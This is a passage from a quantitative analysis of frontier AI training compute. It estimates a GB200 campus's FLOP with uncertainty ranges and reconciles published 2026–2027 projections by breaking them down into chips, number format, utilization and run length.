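368,000 chips × 5e15 FLOP/s ≈ 1.84e21 FLOP/s in FP8

This is about 930,000 H100e by Epoch AI's 8-bit definition.

A quick estimate might then assume an MFU of 35%, a run of 100 days and a goodput of 93%, the share of time that Google's chips spent computing in the *Gemini 2.5* run. With these values, the whole site could perform:

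1.84e21 FLOP/s × 0.35 × 0.93 × 8.64e6 seconds ≈ 5.2e27 FLOP

A run on 30% of the chips would get about 1.6e27 FLOP.

The arithmetic is right, but the MFU is too high. A rate of 35% is normal as a share of the BF16 peak, but this calculation applies it to the FP8 peak, which is twice as high. Each chip would have to average 1.75e15 FLOP/s. Nvidia describes 1.648e15 FLOP/s, set on the newer GB300, as a world record for pretraining DeepSeek-V3. In Nvidia's *Performance*, a page of training benchmarks, mixture-of-experts models on GB200s run at 11% to 26% of the FP8 peak. Only Llama 3.1 405B, which isn't a mixture-of-experts model, exceeds 35%. The benchmarks are also short tests on at most 256 GB200s, and they don't include reinforcement learning.

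The central values from the earlier sections, which cover a whole run including reinforcement learning, are better supported.

| Input | Quick estimate | Better-supported value |
|---|---|---|
| Single-run share of the site | 30% | 60% |
| Run length | 100 days | 150 days |
| MFU, as a share of the FP8 peak | 35% | 10% |
| Goodput | 93% | 85% |

The estimate becomes:

368,000 chips × 5e15 FLOP/s × 0.60 × 12.96e6 seconds × 0.10 × 0.85 ≈ 1.2e27 FLOP

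This is only about a fifth below the quick estimate, but the agreement is a coincidence. The lower MFU divides the result by 3.5, while the longer run and larger share together triple it. For the whole site, where the share doesn't matter, the estimate falls from 5.2e27 to 2.0e27 FLOP.

Software improvements could make the assumed 10% MFU too low. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports 1.05e15 FLOP/s per chip for DeepSeek-V3 on GB200s, and the newer benchmarks reach 1.29e15. Counting six operations per active parameter per token, as the training compute formula does, lowers the newer figure to 1.10e15, or 22% of the FP8 peak. That is at the top of the pretraining range given earlier, so the range still looks reasonable. If MFU averaged 15% over the whole run instead of 10%, the estimate would rise to 1.8e27 FLOP.

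### A low and a high value for each input

All the ranges should cover the same probability. Otherwise, one input could seem more uncertain than another just because its range is a 95% interval and the other's is an 80% interval. The ranges here cover 80%, from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

Some published ranges need converting. Epoch AI's range for IT overhead, 1.00 to 1.35, covers 90%. For a lognormal distribution, whose logarithm follows a bell curve, a 90% range is 3.29 standard deviations wide on the logarithmic scale and an 80% range is 2.56 wide. The narrower range therefore has a high-to-low ratio of:

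e^(ln 1.35 × 2.56 ÷ 3.29) ≈ 1.26

This gives an overhead of 1.01 to 1.28, centered on 1.14. Multiplying this range by the server power of 1,833 W gives 1,860 to 2,350 W per chip.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Reason for the low and high values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility power working during the run | 0.75 GW | 1 GW | 1.3 GW | A quarter of the site isn't working yet; the announced 1 GW was really IT power |
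| Peak PUE | 1.15 | 1.3 | 1.5 | Slightly better than the default for hyperscalers; slightly worse than the default for others |
| IT power per chip | 1,860 W | 2,090 W | 2,350 W | Uncertain power use by equipment outside the AI servers |
| Single-run share | 30% | 60% | 95% | Llama 4 Behemoth's probable share; every chip except spares |
| Run length | 90 days | 150 days | 270 days | Two months of pretraining and one of reinforcement learning; about the best length with recent rates of progress |
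| MFU, share of FP8 peak | 6% | 10% | 17.5% | Mostly reinforcement learning; mostly efficient pretraining |
| Goodput | 70% | 85% | 95% | Long pauses after failures; the best results from smaller clusters |

Higher values of peak PUE and power per chip mean less compute, but only the ratio of high to low matters for the uncertainty.

Combining the first two ranges gives a high-to-low ratio of 1.84 for IT power. This may be slightly low, since the error margin in Epoch AI's *Methodology* implies 1.96.

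Peak speed has no range because the example specifies the chip and Nvidia publishes its peak speed. The developer might train in another number format, but this would change the actual speed much less than the peak. In the benchmarks on GB200s, switching from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers made training 38% faster for Llama 3.1 405B and only 3% faster for Nemotron 3 Super, a mixture-of-experts model. The MFU range is wide enough to cover such differences. It doesn't account for using the wrong peak speed with a given MFU, which is a mistake that should be corrected.

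### How much each input contributes

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. If the inputs are independent, the variances of those logarithms add up. The standard deviation of each logarithm is proportional to ln *r*, where *r* is the input's high-to-low ratio, so its variance is proportional to (ln *r*)². Hence:

**contribution of an input = (ln *r*)² ÷ sum of (ln *r*)² for all inputs**

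| Input | *r* | ln *r* | (ln *r*)² | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-run share | 3.17 | 1.15 | 1.33 | 32% |
| Run length | 3.00 | 1.10 | 1.21 | 29% |
| MFU | 2.92 | 1.07 | 1.15 | 27% |
| Facility power | 1.73 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 7% |
| Goodput | 1.36 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 2% |
| Peak PUE | 1.30 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 2% |
| IT power per chip | 1.26 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 1% |
| Total | | | 4.20 | 100% |

Because of the squaring, run length contributes 13 times as much as goodput, although its high-to-low ratio is only 2.2 times as large.

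The combined high-to-low ratio is e^√4.20, or about 7.8, which is a factor of √7.8 ≈ 2.8 in either direction. The 80% range is therefore about 4e26 to 3e27 FLOP. Combining all the favorable values would give an estimate 107 times higher than combining all the unfavorable ones, but both combinations are extremely unlikely.

Knowing the site's facility power, PUE and power per chip exactly would reduce the ratio only from 7.8 to 7.0. Knowing any one of the share, the run length or the MFU exactly would reduce it to between 5.4 and 5.7. Satellite images and permits are most useful for establishing that the site exists and when it will open. Once it is running, news about how the company uses it is more useful.

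### Getting the range by simulation

To find the range, a Monte Carlo simulation draws a random value for each input from its distribution, applies the formula and records the result. One draw might be 0.9 GW, a PUE of 1.25, 2,200 W per chip, a 45% share, 200 days, an MFU of 8% and a goodput of 90%, which gives 9.2e26 FLOP. After 50,000 draws, the number Denain and Wu used for their cost estimates, the simulation sorts the results. The 5,000th lowest is the 10th percentile and the 45,000th is the 90th.

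If every input has a lognormal distribution that matches its low and high values, the simulation will reproduce the ratio of 7.8, apart from small random errors, with a range of 3.9e26 to 3.0e27 FLOP. The median will be 1.1e27, slightly below the earlier 1.2e27, mainly because the 60% share is above the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale.

But lognormal distributions have no upper limit, so about 8% of the draws for the share and 4% of those for goodput would exceed 100%. A simulation can use distributions that stop at 100%, which are harder to include in the formula.

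Sampling can also handle an input with two possible meanings. Epoch AI treats OpenAI's disclosed power as IT power in 90% of draws. In the other 10%, it treats the figure as facility power and divides by a PUE that is usually between 1.1 and 1.7. The resulting distribution is lopsided, with a median of 1,950 MW and a 90% interval of 1,441 to 2,291 MW. An estimator unsure whether "1 GW" means IT power or facility power could do the same here instead of extending the power range to 1.3 GW.

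To rank the inputs by how much uncertainty each one adds, the estimator can hold them at their central values one at a time, rerun the simulation and see how much the range of results narrows.

### Does the ranking hold?

The top three inputs contribute similar amounts, and their ranges are partly based on judgment. The table gives the contributions under other assumptions. "Site" combines facility power, PUE and power per chip.

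| Case | Combined ratio | Share | Length | MFU | Site | Goodput |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ranges | 7.8 | 32% | 29% | 27% | 10% | 2% |
| Pretraining only | 6.2 | 40% | 25% | 20% | 13% | 3% |
| Share between 50% and 95% | 6.1 | 13% | 37% | 35% | 13% | 3% |
| Site still under construction | 10 | 25% | 23% | 22% | 29% | 2% |
| Share fixed at 100% | 5.4 | none | 42% | 40% | 15% | 3% |
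| Share fixed at 100%, length also fixed | 3.6 | none | none | 69% | 26% | 6% |
| Share and length negatively correlated | 5.5 | 24% | 20% | 39% | 15% | 3% |

The order of the first three changes easily. If the company had said the campus was mainly for one run, a share of 50% to 95% would be more reasonable, and the share would drop from first to third.

For a site under construction, the estimate also depends on the opening date. At the growth rate of the largest single site, a six-month error in that date changes the estimated capacity by a factor of 1.8 in either direction. With that range, the site's power becomes the largest source of uncertainty. Permits and satellite images are therefore much more useful before a site opens than afterwards.

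A site-capacity calculation sets the share to 100%, which removes the most uncertain input. If the calculation also fixes the length, as when an analyst estimates what a site could do in 100 days, MFU contributes more than two-thirds of the remaining uncertainty. The resulting narrow range applies only to the site's capacity.

The share and the length may also depend on each other. A company that wants a model sooner may use more chips for less time, and one that needs chips for its customers may train more slowly on fewer. With a correlation of ρ between the logarithms of the two inputs, the combined ratio *R* becomes:

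**(ln *R*)² = sum of (ln *r*)² + 2ρ × ln *r*(share) × ln *r*(length)**

With ρ = −0.5, the total falls from 4.20 to 2.94 and the ratio from 7.8 to 5.5. If the reduction is split evenly between the share and the length, MFU becomes the largest contributor. With a perfect negative correlation, the ratio would be 3.6, almost the same as if the estimator knew both the share and the length. In that case the company would in effect use a fixed number of chip-days, so reporting the total chip-hours would be more useful than reporting the chips and the dates separately.

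The correlation could also be positive, since a company that gives one model unusually high priority may give it both more chips and more time. With ρ = +0.5, the ratio would rise to about 10. The evidence is too weak to settle on a value, but a negative one seems more likely because customers and other research need the same chips.

Run length and MFU are probably correlated too, since extra reinforcement learning often lengthens runs and lowers their average MFU. Pretraining alone, at its central values of 95 days and 15% MFU, gives 1.16e27 FLOP, so the last 55 days of the 150-day run contribute only about 5% of the estimated total. A correlation of −0.5 between run length and MFU would reduce the original ratio from 7.8 to 5.7.

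A larger share can also lower goodput, because more chips fail. But even a correlation of −0.5 between share and goodput would only reduce the original ratio to 7.1.

MFU is the only input that contributes about a fifth or more in every case. If the share and the length are independent, the length contributes at least as much as MFU whenever the estimator has to forecast the length. The share does too, unless the company has said enough to narrow the share's range. Goodput never contributes more than 6%.

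### What to report with the estimate

The European Commission expects developers to estimate their own training compute within a margin of 30% and to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. Outsiders can't match that margin, but they can document their estimates in the same way. They can also follow two of the Commission's conventions by counting every operation equally, whatever its number format, and leaving out calculations that the chips repeat only to save memory.

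A reader needs the following information to check an estimate or update it:

- **Scope:** whether the total is for one run or the whole site, and whether it includes reinforcement learning and synthetic data.
- **Power and chips:** whether the power is facility or IT power, the date it applies to, the peak PUE, and what counts as one chip.
- **Speed:** the chip's peak in a stated number format without sparsity, and an MFU measured against the same peak.
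- **Lost time:** what goodput covers and whether the MFU already includes any of it.
- **Share and length:** the site or fleet that the share refers to, the dates of the run, and any chips that join or leave during it.
- **Uncertainty:** a low, central and high value for each input, the probability the range covers, the reason for it, and any correlations.
- **Result:** a central estimate and a range, rounded to one or two digits, with the inputs that contribute most.

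For this example, the result could read: "A final training run on this campus, including reinforcement learning, would use about 1.2e27 FLOP (80% range: 4e26 to 3e27). This assumes the site is finished and the run uses 60% of its GB200s for 150 days, at 10% of their FP8 peak and 85% goodput. The share of GB200s used, the length of the run and the utilization account for nearly 90% of the uncertainty, if all errors are independent."

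## Why published projections for 2026 and 2027 differ

Published projections for 2026 and 2027 run from about 1e27 to 2e29 FLOP, a factor of about 150. They differ partly because they measure different things. A forecast gives the compute its author expects a model to be trained with. A scenario gives the training compute in one imagined course of events. A capacity calculation gives the compute a set of chips could deliver if a single run used all of them for a stated time.

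The forecasts and scenarios differ most in how much chip-time (chips × days) they give one run, and the capacity calculations differ most in which chips they count. Assumptions about utilization differ much less.

### The projections and their inputs

In late 2024, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute online, expected training systems of about 1 GW to start producing models of 5e27 FLOP in 2026. Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) gives 4e27 FLOP for a 2026 model trained at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene. In 2026, Nesov estimated 1.3e27 FLOP for that year's models and 6e27 FLOP for 2027 models. All these figures cover pretraining only.

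Dean's figures come from the AI 2027 scenario, in which a fictional leading company finishes a model called Agent-1 in February 2026 and Agent-2 in March 2027. Dean calls the projections of chip production and each company's share "informed", but calls the division of compute within the company a best guess. The projected training runs depend on that guess and on the scenario's rapid progress.

The other three are capacity calculations. Lee expected that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin could complete over 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's undated calculation gives 5e28 FLOP for 10 GW of facility power. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that the US government could reach 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2027 if it pooled private companies' chips and spent as large a share of GDP as it did on the Apollo program. The paper doesn't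 predict that such a project will happen.

| Projection | Type | Chips in the run | Format | Utilization | Length | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov, late 2024, for 2026 | Forecast | about 500,000 Blackwells, 1 GW | BF16 | 40% | 4 months | whole system | 5e27 |
| *Slowdown After 2028*, 2025, for 2026 | Forecast | 400,000–500,000 Blackwells | BF16 | 40% | 3.5 months | whole site | 4e27 |
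| Nesov, 2026, for 2026 | Forecast | 200,000 H100s, 300 MW | FP8 | 40% | 3 months | 15–30% of fleet power | 1.3e27 |
| Nesov, 2026, for 2027 | Forecast | about 400,000 Blackwells, 1 GW | FP8 | 40% | 3 months | 25–33% of fleet power | 6e27 |
| Dean, April 2025, Agent-1 | Scenario | 0.65 million H100e | 16-bit | 30% | July 2025 to February 2026 | 40% of fleet | 4e27 |
| Dean, April 2025, Agent-2 | Scenario | 1.9 million H100e | 16-bit | 30% | April 2026 to March 2027 | 36% of fleet | 2e28 |
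| Lee, December 2025, Fairwater Wisconsin | Capacity | whole site at the end of 2027 | 16-bit | not stated | 1 month | 100% | 4.7e27 |
| Epoch AI, undated, 10 GW | Capacity | 3.7 million GB200-generation chips | FP8 | 30% | 100 days | 100% | 5e28 |
| Berg and Ho, July 2025, national project | Capacity | 27 million H100e | FP8 | 40% | 100 days | 100% | 2e29 |

The 4 months in the first row is the length Nesov used for other systems at the time, and it reproduces the 5e27 FLOP figure. Lee's result is 225 times GPT-4's 2.1e25 FLOP.

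Dean gives several utilization rates. The table of yearly compute budgets uses 30%, while a chart of the leading company's compute and one footnote use 40%. Another footnote has 35% for pretraining and 20% for post-training. The published totals fit 30% best. Four million H100e working throughout 2026 would perform 3.8e28 FLOP at 30% and 5.0e28 at 40%, and Dean's budget for the year is 4e28. A rate of 30% also comes closer than 40% to the total for each of the scenario's five training runs. It is roughly what the separate rates for pretraining and post-training give with Dean's 60:40 division of training compute for 2024:

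0.6 × 35% + 0.4 × 20% = 29%

With Dean's 40:60 division for 2026, the same calculation gives 26%, so 30% may be slightly high for Agent-2 even on Dean's own assumptions.

Berg and Ho's article contains three totals. A calculation from spending, at $244 billion a year for three years, gives 1.2e29 FLOP. A second calculation, from trends in Nvidia's sales, gives 27 million H100e, which the text converts to "around 3e29 FLOP". The headline figure is 2e29. With the 40% utilization and 8-bit speeds of the spending calculation, the chips would perform:

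27e6 × 2e15 FLOP/s × 0.40 × 8.64e6 seconds ≈ 1.9e29 FLOP

So the headline figure follows from these inputs, but 3e29 would require a utilization of 64%.

### AI 2027 and Nesov's estimate for 2027

Because each projection is a product, the ratio between two of them is the product of the ratios between their inputs:

**ratio of results = hardware × format × utilization × length**

Here "hardware" is the combined 16-bit speed of the chips in the run. "Format" is 1 for a projection that uses 16-bit speeds and 2 for one that uses FP8 on Hopper or Blackwell chips.

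Dean's estimate for Agent-2 assumes a world total of 38 million H100 equivalents (H100e). The leading company has 14% of these and uses 36% of its share for training, which comes to 1.92 million H100e at 1e15 FLOP/s each. The run lasts about 355 days if it starts at the beginning of April and ends in late March of the next year. Nesov's estimate assumes 1 GW of capacity, which holds 730,000 to 930,000 compute dies. The middle of that range is about 800,000 dies, or 400,000 chips.

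| Input | Agent-2 | Nesov's 2027 model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1.92e21 FLOP/s | 1.0e21 FLOP/s | 1.9 |
| Format | 16-bit (1) | FP8 (2) | 0.5 |
| Utilization | 30% | 40% | 0.75 |
| Length | 355 days | 91 days | 3.9 |
| Result | 1.8e28 FLOP | 6.3e27 FLOP | 2.8 |

The rounded results, 2e28 and 6e27, would give a ratio of 3.3 instead of 2.8.

Dean's projection for Agent-2 uses nearly twice as much hardware as Nesov's, but their theoretical speeds are almost identical, at 1.92e21 and 2.0e21 FLOP/s. This is because Dean's figure is for 16-bit arithmetic and Nesov's is for 8-bit (FP8), which runs about twice as fast on the same chips. Dean's 1.92 million H100e is equivalent to 766,000 GB200s, which would need about 1.6 GW of IT power at 2,090 W each.

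Run length is the largest factor, mainly because Agent-2's total includes post-training. Under Dean's split between pretraining and post-training, pretraining alone is equivalent to about 118 days on all of the run's chips, instead of 355. The factor of 3.9 is therefore 3.0 from including post-training multiplied by 1.3 from longer pretraining. In 118 days, Agent-2 gets about 5.9e27 FLOP of pretraining, slightly less than Nesov's 6.3e27. Dean and Nesov thus nearly agree on the amount of pretraining in a model finished in 2027, but Dean assumes more chips running for longer, while Nesov assumes a much higher speed per chip.

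Nesov's assumed speed per chip is less plausible than Dean's. At 40% of the FP8 peak, each Blackwell chip would average 2e15 FLOP/s, which is 2.7 times the central value for pretraining given earlier. Dean's 30% of the 16-bit peak is 1.5 times the central value for a whole run. Replacing both rates with those central values would increase the ratio between the two projections from 2.8 to 5.0, because the errors in speed partly cancel the disagreement about chip-time.

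### Where the hardware factor comes from

The factor of 1.9 for hardware combines differences in the size of the company's fleet and the share of it used for the training run. Nesov assumes the company controls 3 to 4 GW at the end of 2026. At 1 million H100e per gigawatt, the midpoint is 3.5 million H100e, compared with 5.3 million in Dean's scenario. Dean uses 36% of the fleet for the run, and Nesov uses about 29%. Fleet size contributes a factor of 1.5, and the share contributes a factor of 1.3.

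Nesov's fleet estimate of 3 to 4 GW is lower partly because it excludes the chips that cloud companies use to serve a developer's models to their own customers. Some third-party forecasts of 5 to 6 GW for OpenAI and Anthropic include those chips. Nesov's 1 GW run would be 17% to 20% of a 5 to 6 GW fleet.

Dean's fleet assumptions fit later evidence well. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were operating worldwide at the end of 2025 and that the total was growing about threefold a year. If that growth continues steadily, the average from April 2026 to late March 2027 will be about 38 million, the same as Dean's figure. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100e, growing fourfold a year, would average about 5.1 million over the same period, or just under 14% of the world total. The agreement depends on how soon new chips start operating after they are sold. Epoch AI's 16 million assumes a delay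 of one quarter. A delay of two quarters would reduce it to 12 million and the world average to about 28 million.

Growth in OpenAI's fleet is less certain than growth in the world total. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Publications* puts the growth in compute spending at threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic. If OpenAI's fleet also grew only threefold, its average would be about 4 million H100e, and Agent-2's hardware would be a quarter smaller.

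The weaker part of Dean's projection is its assumption about how the company uses its fleet. Using 36% of the fleet for nearly a year would devote 35% of the year's chip-time to one line of models. Nesov's run would use only 6% to 8% of the annual chip-time of a fleet that stayed the same size. GPT-4.5 probably used about 10% of OpenAI's chip-time in 2024.

Dean assigns all of the company's training compute to one model at a time, which leaves none for smaller models or failed attempts. Halving the share to allow for them would reduce the estimate for Agent-2 from 1.8e28 to 8.8e27 FLOP. Nesov makes a similar simplification by leaving out post-training, which lowers the estimate instead of raising it.

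### Nesov's revision for 2026

Nesov's forecast for 2026 models fell from 5e27 FLOP in late 2024 to 1.3e27 in 2026. The unrounded inputs give a ratio of 4.2, which splits as follows:

| Input | Late 2024 | 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 1,000 MW | 300 MW | 3.3 |
| 16-bit speed per megawatt | 1.25e18 FLOP/s (Blackwell) | 0.67e18 FLOP/s (H100) | 1.9 |
| Format | BF16 (1) | FP8 (2) | 0.5 |
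| Utilization | 40% | 40% | 1.0 |
| Length | 4 months | 3 months | 1.3 |

The largest change is in the share of power assumed to go to one training run. In late 2024, Nesov treated a company's new gigawatt as one training system. Nesov's later estimate starts from a company's total of 1 to 2 GW at the end of 2025 and assigns 300 MW of that to pretraining. Nesov also switched from assuming the newest chips to assuming H100s or Amazon's Trainium2, because the chips available for a run of several months before release are often a generation old.

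The switch to FP8 makes the revision look half as large. If Nesov had kept using BF16, the 2026 figure would have been 6.3e26 and the forecast would have fallen by a factor of 8.3. Nesov switched because Rubin's FP8 arithmetic is much faster. This is a reasonable basis for changing the format, but it doesn't justify keeping utilization at 40%, because actual speeds rise less than peak speeds.

*Slowdown After 2028* also changes the forecast for Abilene. Nesov now expects a system of about that size to train the models of 2027 instead of 2026. The compute estimate still rose from 4e27 to 6e27, because doubling the speed for FP8 outweighed slightly fewer chips and a shorter run.

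### Whether the answer depends on the pair

The table compares five pairs of forecasts and scenarios. The last column multiplies hardware by length, which gives the ratio of chip-time in H100e-days.

| Larger ÷ smaller | Ratio | Hardware | Format | Utilization | Length | Chip-time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-2 ÷ Nesov's 2027 model | 2.8 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 3.9 | 7.5 |
| Agent-1 ÷ Nesov's 2026 model | 3.1 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.6 | 8.3 |
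| Nesov's late 2024 forecast ÷ Nesov's 2026 model | 4.2 | 6.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 8.3 |
| Agent-2 ÷ *Slowdown After 2028* | 4.4 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| Nesov's 2027 model ÷ *Slowdown After 2028* | 1.6 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Which factor is largest depends on the pair. It is length in both comparisons with Agent-2, hardware in the second and third rows, and format in the last. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the size of the factor is 2.4 for hardware, 2.2 for length, 1.7 for format and 1.2 for utilization. The five pairs are drawn from six projections and aren't independent, so these averages can't show whether hardware or length matters more.

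The chip-time results are more consistent. In the first four rows, the larger projection gives its run 6 to 8 times as much chip-time as the smaller one. In three of those rows, the smaller projection makes up part of the difference by assuming twice the peak speed per chip. The last row is the exception because both projections describe nearly the same run on nearly the same hardware and differ mainly in the format they assume.

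Forecasts differ mostly because they make different assumptions about how much of a company's chip-time goes into one model. That amount depends on what share of the company's chips a single training run uses, how long the run lasts, and whether the total includes post-training. A forecaster who correctly predicts the number of chips in the world can still produce an estimate several times too high or too low if the company divides its chips differently than assumed.

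In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) assume that the largest run takes between 5% and 50% of all the training compute used in its year, a tenfold uncertainty. Their median forecast is two models above 1e27 FLOP by the end of 2026 and ten by the end of 2027, with none above 1e28 until 2028.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reaches a similar ranking by a different method. It projects the largest run from the cluster's cost, the computing speed per dollar and the length of the run. The first model above 1e28 FLOP appears in 2027 in its aggressive scenario, 2028 in the median one and 2029 in the conservative one. Each scenario assumes a different level of investment, which determines how much hardware the run has. By 2030, the largest cluster costs $30 billion in the conservative scenario and $1 trillion in the aggressive one.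 This is a factor of 33, although the accompanying sensitivity analysis gives a factor of about 300. Both are much larger than the factors of 3 to 10 it gives for hardware efficiency and training time.

Epoch AI's forecast also avoids the number-format problem in Nesov's estimates, because it starts from the speed an H100 achieves in practice. Epoch AI notes that this speed could be 50% of the 16-bit peak or 25% of the 8-bit peak, so the forecast doesn't double when the format changes. The forecast's run length starts at 100 days and grows by about 13% a year in the median case. After two years it is about 128 days, which is much closer to Nesov's three months than to Dean's year.

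The same analysis gives a rough check on the size of a 2026 run. In the median scenario, all notable training runs together need about 1 GW throughout 2026, and the largest run has about a fifth of the total compute. A fifth of a gigawatt for a year uses as much energy as 730 MW for 100 days, which is between Nesov's earlier estimate of 1 GW and later estimate of 300 MW.

### What separates the capacity calculations

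A monthly figure and a 100-day figure are comparable only once they cover the same period. Over 100 days, Fairwater Wisconsin could complete about 740 runs of GPT-4's size, a total of 1.6e28 FLOP. Comparing Lee's monthly total directly with the 10 GW calculation would make run length look like the largest difference, though neither article predicts how long a run will last.

Lee doesn't state a utilization rate. If the site reached 34%, Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, its chips would be equivalent to about 5.3 million H100s at 16-bit speeds. The first three comparisons below use 34% where they need a utilization rate.

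| Larger ÷ smaller, over 100 days | Ratio | Hardware | Format | Utilization | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National project ÷ 10 GW | 3.9 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 10 GW ÷ Fairwater Wisconsin | 3.1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| National project ÷ Fairwater Wisconsin | 12 | 5.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| National project ÷ Nesov's 2027 model (91 days) | 30 | 27 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Hardware is the largest factor in three of the four rows, and format matters slightly more in the other. The last row compares a capacity calculation with a forecast. Nesov's estimate assumes the same format and utilization as Berg and Ho's, and almost the same training length. Nearly all of the thirtyfold difference between them comes from counting one company's gigawatt in one case and a country's pooled chips in the other, so a better estimate of utilization could not reconcile them.

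Berg and Ho estimate that pooling chips in a national project would multiply the compute available to the largest project by 4 to 5, even if the government didn't speed up the construction of power plants. Competing companies won't pool their chips, so the national project's total is best read as an upper limit that could be reached only through a political decision. It shouldn't be averaged with forecasts for companies.

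The national project has 2.9 times as much computing capacity as the 10 GW calculation assumes, but Berg and Ho estimate that it needs only 7.4 GW. That implies nearly four times as much capacity per watt. Berg and Ho expect chips to become 40% more energy-efficient each year, which explains some of the difference. But they also include a utilization of 0.4 in the power calculation, apparently assuming that chips running at 40% of their peak speed draw 40% of their peak power.

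Chips that are waiting for data still use a lot of power, and a site has to supply the peak. Without the factor of 0.4, Berg and Ho's assumptions give 18.5 GW instead of 7.4 GW. With the GB200-generation chips used in the 10 GW calculation, the project would need about 29 GW. These higher figures greatly weaken their conclusion that power wouldn't limit the project for some time. They calculated the 2e29 FLOP from the number of chips, so the higher power requirement doesn't change it directly, but it makes a single site of that size by the end of 2027 much less plausible.

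Capacity calculations also depend on when the hardware is ready. Lee's figure assumes that Fairwater Wisconsin will be complete by the end of 2027, but Epoch AI has since moved the expected completion to the second quarter of 2028. Epoch AI's 10 GW calculation has no date, and it uses GB200-generation chips although a site that large would probably have newer ones. It shows what 10 GW could do with existing hardware, but not whether anyone will have that much power for one run in 2027.

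### The same hardware at measured speeds

The projections are easier to compare when they all use the same utilization assumptions and allow for failures. The right-hand column below keeps each projection's chips and training time but applies the central values from the earlier sections: 30% of the 16-bit peak for pretraining, 20% for runs that include reinforcement learning, and 85% goodput. The capacity calculations use the pretraining rate.

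| Projection | Original result | At measured speeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nesov, late 2024, for 2026 | 5e27 | 3.4e27 |
| *Slowdown After 2028*, for 2026 | 4e27 | 2.6e27 |
| Nesov, 2026, for 2026 | 1.3e27 | 4e26 |
| Nesov, 2026, for 2027 | 6e27 | 2.0e27 |
| Dean, Agent-1 | 4e27 | 2.2e27 |
| Dean, Agent-2 | 2e28 | 1.0e28 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, 100 days | 1.6e28 | 1.2e28 |
| 10 GW | 5e28 | 2.0e28 |
| National project | 2e29 | 6e28 |

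More accurate utilization figures lower every projection, by a factor of 1.3 to 3.3. The projections that combine 40% utilization with FP8 speeds fall the most. The highest and lowest projections both make that assumption, so they still differ by a factor of about 150.

The third row shows why the restated values shouldn't be taken too literally. At measured speeds, 200,000 H100s would give a 2026 model only about 4e26 FLOP in three months, slightly less than the largest known run of 2025. If the largest models of 2026 had more compute than that, their developers used more or newer chips, trained for longer, or got more FLOP from each chip than the central values imply.

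### Trend extrapolation as a cross-check

A forecaster can skip the hardware altogether and extend the historical trend in training compute. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known run at about 5e26 FLOP, and puts the growth of frontier training compute at fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of four to six. Two years of growth at that rate give:

5e26 FLOP × 5² ≈ 1.2e28 FLOP in July 2027

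The interval for the growth rate alone gives a range of 8e27 to 1.8e28. The trend reaches about 7e27 in March 2027. Agent-2's 2e28 is nearly three times that value and is also above the 1e28 that sixfold growth would produce by then. Nesov's 6e27 for 2027 is close to the trend value for early 2027 and about half the value for July. Nesov's 1.3e27 for 2026 is about half the trend value for July and a quarter of the value for December.

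The growth rates that forecasters use look more different than they are.

| Source | Growth per year | What grows | From 5e26 in July 2025 to July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, trend | 5 | Training compute | 1.2e28 |
| Epoch AI, median scenario | 4.6 | Training compute | 1.1e28 |
| *Slowdown After 2028* | 3.55 | Speed of the largest training system | 6.3e27 |
| Dean | 3.4 | Compute of the leading company | 5.8e27 |

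Only the first two of the four rates include the lengthening of training runs. In the historical trend, runs got about 1.4 times longer each year. Dividing 5 by 1.4 gives 3.6, almost the same as the rate in *Slowdown After 2028*. In Epoch AI's median scenario, runs get only about 1.13 times longer each year, which leaves 4.1 for everything else. The sources' hardware estimates are therefore fairly close, and much of the difference between their projections comes from different assumptions about whether runs will keep getting longer.

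Training runs will probably not keep getting longer, since Epoch AI expects the increase to reach its economic limit around 2027. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) calculates that if the increase continued, the largest runs of 2030 could last 16 months. If it stopped, clusters would have to grow faster for training compute to keep growing four to five times a year. If runs got no longer after July 2025 and clusters grew no faster, training compute would reach only 6.4e27 FLOP in July 2027, about half of the simple extrapolation.

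Projections also differ because they start from different dates. At fivefold annual growth, moving the start by six months changes the result by a factor of 2.2. If 5e26 were still the record at the end of 2025, a forecaster who restarted the trend from there would expect 5.6e27 in July 2027 instead of 1.2e28. A trend in records is also weak evidence about how much compute a particular company's next model will use, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) illustrates.

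Projections of when a model will first pass 1e28 FLOP are later than the trend implies. Starting from Grok 4, training compute would reach that level in mid-2027 if it grew fivefold a year, and by September 2027 even if it grew fourfold. Kumar and Manning project 2028, as does Epoch AI's median scenario. Both projections were published before Grok 4's release, but a higher record would only have made their dates earlier. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* is also more cautious than *AI 2027* was, and predicts that growth in training compute will slow.

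The trend can help spot implausible combinations of inputs. A projection several times above it is plausible only if there is a reason one run will get an unusually large amount of chip-time, and a projection several times below it only if there is a reason developers will stop concentrating their chips. But the trend isn't independent evidence about the hardware, because past growth came from the same increases in chips, speed and run length that the other projections extend. It also can't show which of these three will change first.

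## Checking projections against completed training runs

Developers have now released the models that several of these projections were about, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the training compute of their leading models. Most of the forecasts can therefore be compared only with other outside estimates, which often use the same arithmetic.

### The largest known run

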